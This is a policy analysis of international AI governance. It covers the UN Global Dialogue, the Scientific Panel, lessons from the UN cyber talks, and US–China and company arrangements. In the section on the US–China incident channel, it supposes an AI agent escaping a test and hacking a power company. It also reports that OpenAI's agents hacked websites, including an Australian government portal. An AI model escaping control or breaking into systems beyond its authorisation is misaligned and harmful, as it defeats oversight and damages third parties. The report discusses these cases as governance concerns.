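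None of these sources explains the difference. Some counts may have included people who registered but did not come, or who were in Geneva for the AI for Good summit that week. CADE's count is the most detailed because it lists national delegations separately. On that count, at least 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation, although the UN had promoted the Dialogue as giving every country a seat at the table.

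In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against filling the two days with scripted national statements. At three minutes each, statements from 163 delegations would have taken more than eight hours. The organisers instead held a session on each of the four themes, with co-chairs from governments and other groups. They also set aside time for national statements and a final discussion of how the Dialogue relates to other AI meetings. Senior figures from Microsoft, Google and the Indian company Infosys were due to take part, according to Hindustan Times' *Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not*.

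Secretary-General António Guterres made the most ambitious proposals on security. He called for common safety baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods to verify that developers meet them, as a session co-chair recalled in a UN transcript. These would address the Panel's concern about companies testing their own products. Guterres also called for controls on "killer robots" and warned that powerful chips designed for civilian use were reaching the battlefield, according to UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue had no authority to take up this appeal because its mandate is civilian.

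The United States sent a working-level delegation. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission stressed the need for independent scientific evidence and warned of a race to the bottom. They differed mainly in emphasis, but the difference suggests that the EU saw the Panel's work as a basis for policy, while the United States was more interested in spreading the technology.

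China's position is harder to establish because Tanner and colleagues summarise the American and European speeches in Geneva but no Chinese one. They describe China's plans mostly by discussing its own AI conference in Shanghai ten days later, where 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization.

### The co-chairs' summary

The Dialogue's only formal product is the summary by its co-chairs, López and Tammsaar. An abstract on the website of the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

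1. AI offers great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
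4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These areas closely follow the meeting's four themes but omit most of the security content. The third theme covered safe, secure and trustworthy AI and the compatibility of national rules, but only compatibility appears in the list, as a call for "interoperable approaches" in the fourth area. The list also includes human rights from the fourth theme but omits human oversight.

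| Topic | Scientific Panel's report | Co-chairs' four areas of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Companies design most tests; independent assessment is lacking | Not mentioned |
| Human oversight | Not yet a requirement that anyone can measure | Not mentioned |
| Incidents | Some databases exist; reporting rules do not fit AI agents well | Not mentioned |
| Cyber operations | AI helps both attackers and defenders | Not mentioned |
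| Risk in general | Detailed findings on several dangers | Countries should weigh risks against opportunities |
| Capacity | Most countries cannot assess advanced models | A main point in two of the four areas |
| Children | AI-made abuse images are spreading quickly | Named as a priority |

The list covers only points on which the co-chairs saw agreement. Speakers discussed safety at length in the third session, and incident reporting had support, including from civil society groups that wanted countries to use shared frameworks for it. Capacity-building, the governments' first priority, is prominent in the list, but the first priority of most other groups is not. The most likely explanation is that safety and incident reporting did not attract enough agreement, or that the co-chairs chose points to which few governments would object.

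The summary has no legal force, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that it carries less political weight because governments did not negotiate it. But under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs of the 2027 session must take it into account when they consult governments on priorities for AI governance. Supporters of safety testing or incident reporting can still raise these measures in those consultations, but they cannot cite the 2026 list as evidence that countries already agree on them.

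### What participants and critics said

About two weeks after the meeting, Brookings and its partners held a discussion under rules that kept the speakers anonymous. Tanner and colleagues write that several participants saw the Dialogue as a modest success. They valued the Panel's report for taking the UN's work beyond capacity-building into safety and security. More than one thought governments in the global South had gained their first real chance to shape international AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see where it would lead, given the coming change of Secretary-General and the tensions between major powers.

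Participants also saw encouraging similarities between the Panel's findings and those of the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate assessment by a large group of scientists. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Bengio co-chairs the Panel and is the lead author of the other report, which the Panel cites repeatedly.

Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues also criticised the Panel over its independence in "The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence", an article in the online policy journal Tech Policy Press. Panel members promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content. But the UN Secretariat coordinates those staff, and the UN has an interest in a strong role for itself, which is one reason the Panel's favourable comments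 about a UN platform may attract suspicion.

Five civil society coalitions set out mostly practical complaints in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They thanked the co-chairs but said that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that participants had few opportunities to speak directly with governments. They asked the secretariat to help participants from developing countries obtain visas, to confirm speakers individually and to announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. They also wanted the co-chairs to explain their role more clearly.

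These details matter because the Dialogue's main advantage over a negotiation between states is that outsiders can challenge officials in person. If activists from places like Nairobi cannot get visas, or learn of their speaking slots too late to prepare, the meeting loses that advantage, however many people attend.

The coalitions also told the co-chairs what they wanted in the summary. On security, they asked for secure design, a precautionary approach to developing AI, and prohibitions or temporary bans on the most dangerous uses. Their examples included systems that make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats significantly worse, and systems that enable lethal force. The mandate would limit discussion of the second example. The Dialogue could probably discuss an armed police robot, but not the same robot used by an army.

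None of these security requests appears among the four areas of convergence. The coalitions did better on human rights and child protection, where more governments were ready to agree.

### The 2027 session in New York

The May 2027 session will run alongside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation. New co-chairs are already planning it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Their task is harder than that of López and Tammsaar, who only had to agree with each other on the wording of a summary, because governments will have to agree on the "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. If negotiators take that to mean consensus, a few states could keep safety testing or incident reporting out of the text.

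The Panel will present its next annual report at the session and plans shorter briefs before then. The subjects it has named include the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and the use of AI in space, courts and financial markets. It has not named cyber operations, biological misuse or loss of control, but the list is open and the Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. A government that wants more attention to security could start by asking for a brief on one of those three subjects.

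Civil society groups want the new co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Nairobi in December 2026, about halfway between the two Dialogues, and use it to develop the agenda. That would give the IGF a role in UN work on AI that its own resolution did not provide. The coalitions also asked the Dialogue to set up a working group on authentic content and reliable information, with specific results due by the New York meeting.

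Under resolution 79/325, the General Assembly's review of the Compact comes several months after the New York session, although Tanner and colleagues say the two will coincide. Governments can use those months to decide whether to keep both bodies. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the Panel has a three-year remit while the Dialogue has only one more meeting scheduled. If the Assembly kept the Panel and let the Dialogue lapse, it would have to find another place for the Panel's scientists to present their findings to governments.

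## How to tell whether a forum had influence: the UN cyber talks as a test case

When governments review the Global Digital Compact in 2027, they will have to judge a Global Dialogue that has met only twice. The UN's talks on how states behave in cyberspace have a much longer record. They began in 1998 and have produced agreed norms, a practical tool and a permanent forum. UNIDIR supported them with research and training, as it now does for military AI, so they are also a good place to look for signs of the institute's influence.

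### What activity figures leave out

UNIDIR's 175 events in 2025 drew 21,000 participants, more than twice as many as the year before. Its 132 publications included 21 translations, and people in 193 countries downloaded its work. Demand appears to be growing, but these figures don't measure how anyone used the material. Roughly 6,500 of the participants attended or watched one event, the AI conference in March. The total counts a diplomat who attended for two days the same as a student who watched the video stream for five minutes.

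The institute's AI and cyber policy portals illustrate the problem. In 2024 they had nearly 140,000 views from about 26,000 users, according to UNIDIR. A year later the audience had doubled while total views had fallen by more than half, unless UNIDIR changed how it counted. Yet in both years UNIDIR concluded, in almost the same words, that the portals had increased transparency and boosted trust. The figures are not really a test of that conclusion if opposite trends can support it.

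### Stronger tests

Better evidence comes from people outside the forum. The table gives four kinds, with examples from UNIDIR's annual reports for 2024 and 2025.

| Evidence | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An official document cites the forum's work | The Secretary-General acknowledged a UNIDIR data dashboard in a 2025 report on small arms | A citation may be a courtesy |
| Its proposals appear in an adopted text | The outcome of a 2024 UN conference on small arms reflected UNIDIR's advice on using technology against arms trafficking | Others may have proposed the same thing |
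| Officials credit it | Somalia's National Security Adviser said that more than a decade of work with UNIDIR had helped to end a 32-year arms embargo | Officials have reason to be generous to an organisation that helps them |
| A government or company changes what it does | 21 states have assessed their weapons management with UNIDIR's method | Assessing a problem does not fix it |

None of the four shows what would have happened anyway. Romania, for example, presided over the 2024 conference of the Arms Trade Treaty and used UNIDIR research to prepare a paper on cooperation between government agencies. According to UNIDIR, the conference advanced every recommendation in the paper. The link between study and decision is unusually clear here, but Romania might have made similar recommendations without UNIDIR. To find out, an outsider would need to see earlier drafts of the paper or interview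 the people who wrote them.

Checking dates can help show whether a forum had influence. For instance, parts of the resolutions on military AI match the RAISE themes, but most of those ideas were older than the RAISE brief. Comparing the talks with similar ones in which the forum played no part would help even more.

Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, came close to measuring an effect of this kind. They counted who spoke at all 11 sessions of the UN working group on cyber security that met from 2021 to 2025. Women made 37 per cent of the interventions in the first session and 55 per cent in the sixth. Dominioni and Persi Paoli partly credit a fellowship for women diplomats, which seven governments sponsored and UNIDIR helped to deliver. This explanation is plausible, but women's share may have risen in other UN talks over the same years. UNIDIR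 also published the study, so it was partly assessing its own work.

### From expert groups to a permanent forum

Russia started the UN process on cyber security with a draft resolution, which UNIDIR's *Existing and potential threats* (2026) dates to 1998. Groups of governmental experts did most of the work from 2004. According to ICT4Peace (2026), governments nominated 15 to 20 experts to each group, and the experts met behind closed doors for a couple of years and issued a report only if they all agreed. Four of the six groups agreed on a report.

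The 2015 group agreed on 11 voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. For example, states should respond when another state requests help, and they should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or target the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents.

The expert groups left most countries out. A first working group open to all states reported in 2021. Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, led the second, where the number of states that spoke rose from 77 in the first session to 88 in the last. It worked by consensus, which kept the major powers involved but limited what they could agree on. WiredGov's *UN Norms* (2026) concludes that the final report of July 2025 broke little new ground. According to Digital Watch, Arab states regretted the removal of dedicated sections on international law but joined the consensus. It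 also reports that several Pacific island states said the process had been transformative for small countries.

The main dispute is whether to add legally binding rules to the existing norms. *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that Russia, Iran and Cuba think states put too much emphasis on carrying out those norms and too little on developing new binding rules. EU member states strongly disagree. Russia again called for binding agreements in July 2026, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). On autonomous weapons, however, Russia resists binding rules and several EU governments want them. Governments seem to decide case by case whether to support binding rules, perhaps according to whom they expect a treaty to restrain.

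States carried this dispute into the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on cyber security. The General Assembly endorsed the plan for it in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA. The forum held its first full session in July 2026, and it will meet every year and review its working methods every five years. Any state can still block a decision, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Governments can also exclude outside organisations without giving a reason, and they blocked 50 of the first 92 that applied to take part. Two smaller groups, one on specific threats and one on training and resources, will meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

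### The directory of contact points

The most practical result of the talks is a directory in which each state lists diplomatic and technical officials whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. Suppose a country's hospitals are attacked through servers in a neighbouring state. The government may not know whether its neighbour is responsible, unaware of the attack or also a victim. It can use the directory to find the right official, ask for facts and perhaps get help before anyone makes an accusation.

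UNODA runs the directory. Every six months it emails contacts a "ping" and asks them to confirm receipt. In the first test, they had 24 hours to do so. States have agreed that technical requests should be factual and objective. No form is compulsory, because some states worried that one would slow down an urgent call.

The directory of national contact points took more than ten years to set up. Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026) traces it from a first mention of national contact points in 2013 to a proposal for a directory in 2015 and a decision to create one in 2022. When the directory opened in May 2024, 92 states had named a contact. The total reached 116 in February 2025 (Digital Watch, *Agenda item 5*, 2025) and more than 120 by that October (Digital Watch, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025). Growth had slowed by then, and about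 70 UN members had still not named a contact. UNIDIR's *Global intergovernmental points of contact directory* suggests that some governments do not know about the directory or lack the staff to take part.

In March 2025, more than 130 contacts from some 80 states practised using the directory in a simulation over four days, to try out the diplomatic and technical roles before a real emergency. UNIDIR, with UNODA and the UN's telecommunications agency, helped the working group's chair design and run the exercise. Four months later, states asked UNODA to hold such exercises regularly.

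UNIDIR's part in this is easier to document than its part in the military AI resolutions. The UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) records the institute's support for both the talks and the simulation. An earlier agreed text also names UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal as a way for states to share information. UNIDIR (2023) had studied existing directories in arms control and cyber security and surveyed all member states on how the new directory should work.

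However, UNIDIR can claim only limited credit, because states had decided to create the directory before that study came out, and several had already suggested ping tests or simulations in the working group's early sessions. UNIDIR probably helped governments make an existing idea work. The directory might well exist without the institute, though perhaps with fewer trained people supporting it.

It is harder to say whether the directory has made a difference in a real incident. Some negotiators discussed its value in July 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*:

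- Argentina said that success would depend on states trusting the directory enough to use it, and not only on regular ping tests.
- Vanuatu said that the same handful of officials often had to run several contact networks at once. It asked for clear guidance on which to use for what.
- Tonga called the directory the talks' flagship practical achievement. But when hackers attacked its health system in 2025, help came through relationships it already had with its partners, and it later publicly identified those responsible together with Australia and New Zealand.

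None of the three described using the directory in a real incident. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* summarises the EU's view that the directory is most useful to governments with no regional or bilateral contacts to call. Tonga's experience fits that view. Governments without such contacts may be rivals, and they have little reason to publicise a call that went well. Most UN members have joined the directory, but there is so far no public evidence that it has had an effect.

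### Did the norms change behaviour?

Pawlak's study is one of the most detailed attempts to find out. Pawlak looked for measures in EU laws, policies and institutions that match the aims of the 11 norms, and separately examined EU projects that help other countries apply the norms. Pawlak found 55 matching measures within the EU. The match was closest on protecting critical infrastructure, where EU law often includes duties that regulators can enforce.

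This might look like strong evidence of influence, but Pawlak counted a measure if it served the purpose of a norm, whether or not EU lawmakers had the norm in mind. Most of the measures do not mention the UN at all. Pawlak distinguishes three ways in which a state's practice can come to match a norm:

- **Alignment:** the state already had the practice and promoted it internationally.
- **Adoption:** the state copied the norm into its own rules with few changes.
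- **Adaptation:** the state adjusted the norm to fit its own laws and institutions.

Only adoption and adaptation suggest that the UN changed anything. The EU had strong reasons of its own to protect power grids and hospitals from hackers, so it would probably have passed many of these laws without the norms.

Regional organisations provide more direct evidence. In February 2025 ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, published a checklist for putting the norms into practice, and the African Union is working on guidelines. Neither would make much sense without the UN text. But a checklist doesn't show that states follow the norms, and few governments have described in public how they apply them. Pawlak names Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom among those that have. UNIDIR offers states a survey for this purpose, but only Czechia has published its answers.

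The evidence is weakest on restraint, where it matters most. Pawlak found that the EU had done more to put the positive duties into practice than the prohibitions. But the study could not have found much evidence of restraint, because it left out national measures, and national armed forces and intelligence agencies are the ones that would carry out or call off an attack.

In the working group's final report, states themselves called the continuing increase in malicious incidents, by states and others, "very disturbing". They were especially concerned about attacks on critical infrastructure, which the norms explicitly protect. *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes state-linked operations as persistent.

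More attacks since 2015 do not prove that the norms failed, because far more equipment is now online, more groups know how to attack it, and the numbers might have been higher without the norms. Governments also rarely announce the operations they decide against. A fairer test would compare attacks on targets that the norms protect with attacks on similar unprotected targets, before and after 2015. For example, if attacks on emergency response teams had grown more slowly than attacks on other government offices, that would suggest some restraint. The result would still be rough, because victims do not discover or report every attack.

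For now, there is a much stronger case that the norms affected laws, training and diplomatic argument than that they restrained the states most able to carry out cyberattacks.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The cyber talks took 11 years to get from the first mention of contact points to the launch of the directory, and they continued after two expert groups failed. States passed their first resolution on military AI only in 2024, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of results. But talks on military AI may not have as much time. The Scientific Panel found that AI's hacking ability had improved sharply within a single year. If states took 11 years to develop a tool for today's AI systems, armed forces would probably have replaced those systems by the time it was ready.

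A permanent forum does not guarantee progress either. EU Cyber Direct argues that the working group's deadlines pushed states to agree, and that the Global Mechanism lacks this pressure. The IGF and UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence could have the same problem, since they also have no end date. The Global Dialogue and the Panel at least face a review in 2027.

States also kept firm control of the cyber process. They insisted that every measure remain voluntary and that each government decide what information to share. China and the United States were wary of giving companies specific roles, such as their own contact points. State control probably made it easier for rivals to stay in the talks. States also lead the official talks on military AI, but the United States, which took part in the cyber working group until the end, skipped the June 2026 exchanges and opposes a UN role.

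RAISE and the Centre's Forum cannot make up for that absence, since they include companies and researchers by design and negotiate nothing. But a process that kept companies at a distance would draw on less expertise in AI. Keeping them at a distance was already a weakness in the cyber talks, because private firms run much of the world's digital infrastructure.

The easiest condition for AI diplomats to copy would be the early choice of a modest, practical tool. Dominioni found that proposals for exercises and tests attracted little support on their own but became acceptable as ways to make the directory work. States were much less receptive to measures they considered intrusive, including mandatory message templates, disclosure of their cyber capabilities and a council to decide who was behind an attack.

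The talks on military AI have no equivalent tool yet. UNIDIR's planned lexicon could become one, but there is reason for caution. In the cyber talks, several states wanted a common glossary, but others objected that it would take too long and fail. States agreed only to share their own understanding of technical terms if they wished, which is close to what UNIDIR plans for its lexicon.

Another option would be a contact list for military AI incidents. If an autonomous drone strayed across a border, the neighbouring government would need to know quickly whether it was a malfunction or an attack. Several states at the June 2026 exchanges wanted to work on confidence-building measures, and they could propose such a list in the structured dialogue that the latest resolution provides for. For cyberattacks that use AI, governments could use the existing directory. A list would not require governments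 to reveal anything about their weapons, so it would avoid the objection that stopped the more ambitious cyber proposals.

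## Why leading states and companies can go around UN forums

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up their own channel for AI incidents rather than wait for UN diplomats to propose a contact list. The governments and companies that build the most capable AI can always make their own arrangements, because no UN forum can make them attend. Even when they do attend, they can withhold military facts.

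### Who has the technology and the facts

The United States accounts for about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for about 15 per cent, according to Scientific Panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. A rule that both countries accepted would cover most of the hardware behind advanced AI, while one adopted only by the other 191 UN members would cover about a tenth of it.

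The American government can also examine models before release, whereas the UN's Scientific Panel has to work from what others publish. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a further voluntary arrangement, in which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access. Officials use a classified process to decide which models it covers. The government has also held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

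National decisions count for even more on military AI. Tanner and colleagues describe a memorandum of 5 June 2026 in which Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. American forces must follow that directive, whereas no UN resolution on military AI binds them. Trump also ordered officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Michael Karimian of Microsoft had suggested at the Internet Governance Forum that companies refuse support to military customers over the risk of abuse. A company that did so repeatedly could therefore lose its government work.

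Outsiders can read a published directive, but they cannot check how a unit used an AI system in a particular strike unless the armed force releases its records. Even the governments that endorsed the REAIM principles in February 2026 promised to share information only where national security allowed.

### What the United States rejects

The Trump administration objects to UN authority over AI, but not to every form of international cooperation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it supported joint work among "likeminded nations" and complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, as quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). One of the plan's aims is to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The United States could do this by taking a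 leading role in those bodies, but *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the administration would rather minimise their role.

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council in September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. He repeated this position at an AI summit in New Delhi the following February, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports his reason, that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold back the use of AI.

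That month, the United States voted against appointing the members of the Scientific Panel. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Lauren Lovelace of the US Mission called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The Panel can only summarise research and may not tell governments what to do, so the United States was objecting even to a UN assessment of the evidence. Yet six months earlier, no state had asked for a vote on the resolution that created the Panel.

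UN forums may still have some room for narrower work. In June 2026 a State Department official told Nextgov that the United States opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms". A UN proposal on one such harm would probably meet less resistance than a proposal on AI governance in general.

The administration has also built its own groups. Pax Silica, which the State Department coordinates, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Many signatories want assurances that they will keep their access to advanced American models, which no UN forum can promise. They have not abandoned the UN, however. New members include the Netherlands, which leads the UN resolutions on military AI with South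 Korea, and El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the first Global Dialogue.

### What China supports

China has shown its support for UN processes most clearly by voting for the Scientific Panel and the 2025 resolution on military AI. It also backed a new UN process at the June 2026 exchanges. CSIS argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a way to weaken American leadership in AI and gain soft power. That may be true, but China also has reason to prefer the UN because most members are developing countries and many share China's complaints about access to technology.

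China is pursuing AI governance outside the UN too. In May 2026 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China and the United States, "as two leading AI powers", needed to work together to develop AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China also plans to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at a regional summit where the United States skipped the leaders' session.

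The organisation's 29 signatories include no Western countries and few African ones. Participants in a Brookings discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. They said that China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. So far, the organisation is a weak rival to the UN. It probably appeals to China mainly because, as host, China can shape the agenda in a way it cannot as one of the UN's 193 members.

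### The US–China incident channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the American proposal on 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) describes it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By the end of that week, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. A White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) confirmed the agreement, as did China through Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

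A channel like this could help when neither side knows what is happening. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. China might take the break-in for an attack by the US government, and a quick call from an official with access to the company's records could prevent retaliation. The risk is real, since The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites. The two governments might also tell each other things they would not share with 190 other governments.

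Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, were working on a similar proposal in July. Their paper *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* called a lightweight but formal notification system relatively achievable.

It is much less clear what the governments have built. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who staffs each end of the line. A stolen model, a cyberattack that uses AI and a market crash would involve different ministries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned in July that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

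Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Trump announced that the two leaders would set up "joint guardrails". This was a big change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China catch up. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

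Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of this promise: that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second is far weaker, because a general could approve an offensive and then leave thousands of individual targeting decisions to machines. Diplomats at the CCW have spent years on this distinction.

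Few experts expect the talks to go much further. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cautions against treating the dialogue as a negotiation over limits on AI models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, had proposed limits on both countries, with lighter ones for the United States.

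### Company accords and the G20

Governments can also deal directly with the companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

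The accord includes most of the leading American developers and sets a timetable, both of which UNIDIR's planned framework for industry lacks. None of the accord's six companies is among the framework's named contributors, although some contributors have asked to stay anonymous. Outside audits could also help address the Scientific Panel's complaint that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models. But the audits have not yet taken place, the companies will hire the auditors, the commitments are voluntary, and no Chinese developer is among the six.

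The companies do take part in some UN work. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members, including the presidents or prime ministers of several countries and senior figures from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Anthropic and Google are not on RAISE's public list, so they seem more willing to appear at a UN body that deals with access than at one that deals with weapons. Outside the UN, France invited the heads of AI companies to a lunch with the G7 leaders in June, where they could speak directly to the people who decide policy.

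Britain's plan is the least developed of these alternatives. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

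Civil society groups and others have asked the Global Dialogue for several of the same things. The G20's advantage is that national leaders attend, including those of the United States, China and Russia, and they can instruct their ministries to act. But its declarations are not legally binding, and members normally agree them by consensus, so the American government could block any wording that looked like global governance of AI. Bessent's comments on human involvement suggest that a general statement on human control might survive, but independent checks will be harder to get agreed.

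### Are the UN forums irrelevant?

UN forums are very unlikely to restrain the leading developers by themselves. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel less than a week after it was publicly proposed, while UN members took more than a decade to set up their cyber directory. Participants in the July discussion at Brookings doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial on AI unless the two powers first cooperated on specific issues. They also agreed that any forum would do better if the United States took part.

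Restraint is not their only purpose, however. Their supporters give four other reasons to keep them, and the evidence for these varies.

The best-supported argument is for including countries that small groups leave out. The websites that OpenAI's agents hacked included an Australian government data portal. Under the US–China channel, neither government has to warn Australia about such an incident. As an American ally, Australia could probably get answers from Washington anyway, but many countries could not. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues that the rest of the world has a strong interest in how the US and China handle AI.

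Inclusion also affects whether countries trust the result. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg that some developing countries had suspected "safety" of being a way to deny them the technology, much like the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. Dwan now sees more agreement on managing risk. If Washington and Beijing wrote the safety rules alone, the old suspicion could easily return. The 117 votes for the Scientific Panel show that most governments want a UN role, although voting yes was easy and does not commit them to follow the Panel's advice.

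There is also good evidence that the forums keep rivals in contact. RAISE's members include Russian and Chinese researchers. According to Boston 25 News, UNIDIR's Director, Robin Geiss, said in October 2026 that the Centre of Excellence had received funding from all five major nuclear powers. One of them, the United States, was rejecting a UN role in AI at the time. Funding research is easier than accepting rules, but the US contribution suggests that American officials see some use in UNIDIR.

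These contacts probably matter more for Russia than for China, because China can now speak directly to the United States about AI and Russia has no part in that channel. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in November, but they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Nobody has shown that any contact through RAISE changed a government's position.

Supporters also argue that UN forums draft language that others can use. ASEAN did this in cyber security when it based its checklist on the UN norms. The evidence for AI is much weaker. Bessent's promise of human involvement resembles many UN texts, but the idea is so common that it could have come from elsewhere.

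The need for shared terms is easier to show. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", yet Xinhua announced an "AI dialogue". Neither side has said publicly what counts as an incident. UNIDIR's planned lexicon could give them several definitions to choose from. Conversely, if the two powers agreed on a definition themselves, UN diplomats would have a text that both had already accepted.

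The last argument is that UN forums continue between summits. The UN's cyber talks did survive two failed expert groups, but the Global Dialogue has only one more session scheduled, so it is no more secure than the US–China talks. Those talks have moved forward mainly when the two presidents met, in May, September and November, and a fourth meeting is likely at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Asia Society points out that senior American officials change with each administration, which makes it hard to follow through.

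### The cost of too many meetings

Even a government that wants to work through the UN has to decide which meetings to attend. The list below covers some of the main AI meetings, inside and outside the UN, in six weeks of 2026.

| Dates | Meeting | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | UN exchanges on military AI | Geneva |
| 18–19 June | UNIDIR's Global Conference | Geneva |
| 25–26 June | Pax Silica summit | Washington |
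| 6–7 July | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Geneva |
| 6–10 July | World Summit on the Information Society Forum | Geneva |
| 7–10 July | AI for Good summit | Geneva |
| 17–20 July | World AI Conference and a ministry-backed meeting on AI governance | Shanghai |

On 7 July, three of these meetings were in session in Geneva at once. A large embassy could send someone to each, but a small one might have a single official covering all digital subjects, who would have to miss two of them. Holding meetings together saves money on flights but does not save the official's time, and preparation takes longer than the meeting itself because someone has to read the drafts and consult several ministries.

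Vanuatu's complaint that the same few officials have to run several cyber contact networks is one sign of this strain. At least 30 UN members were absent from the first Global Dialogue, which may be another sign, although some may have stayed away for other reasons. Opening another forum could hurt the countries with the fewest specialists most.

Overlap can also delay decisions. Many states put off a working group on military AI because they were waiting for the outcome of the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. The CCW, the First Committee, REAIM, the Global Dialogue and the US–China talks now all cover human control, and Britain wants the G20 to cover it too. If each produces slightly different wording, a government or company can cite whichever version suits it best.

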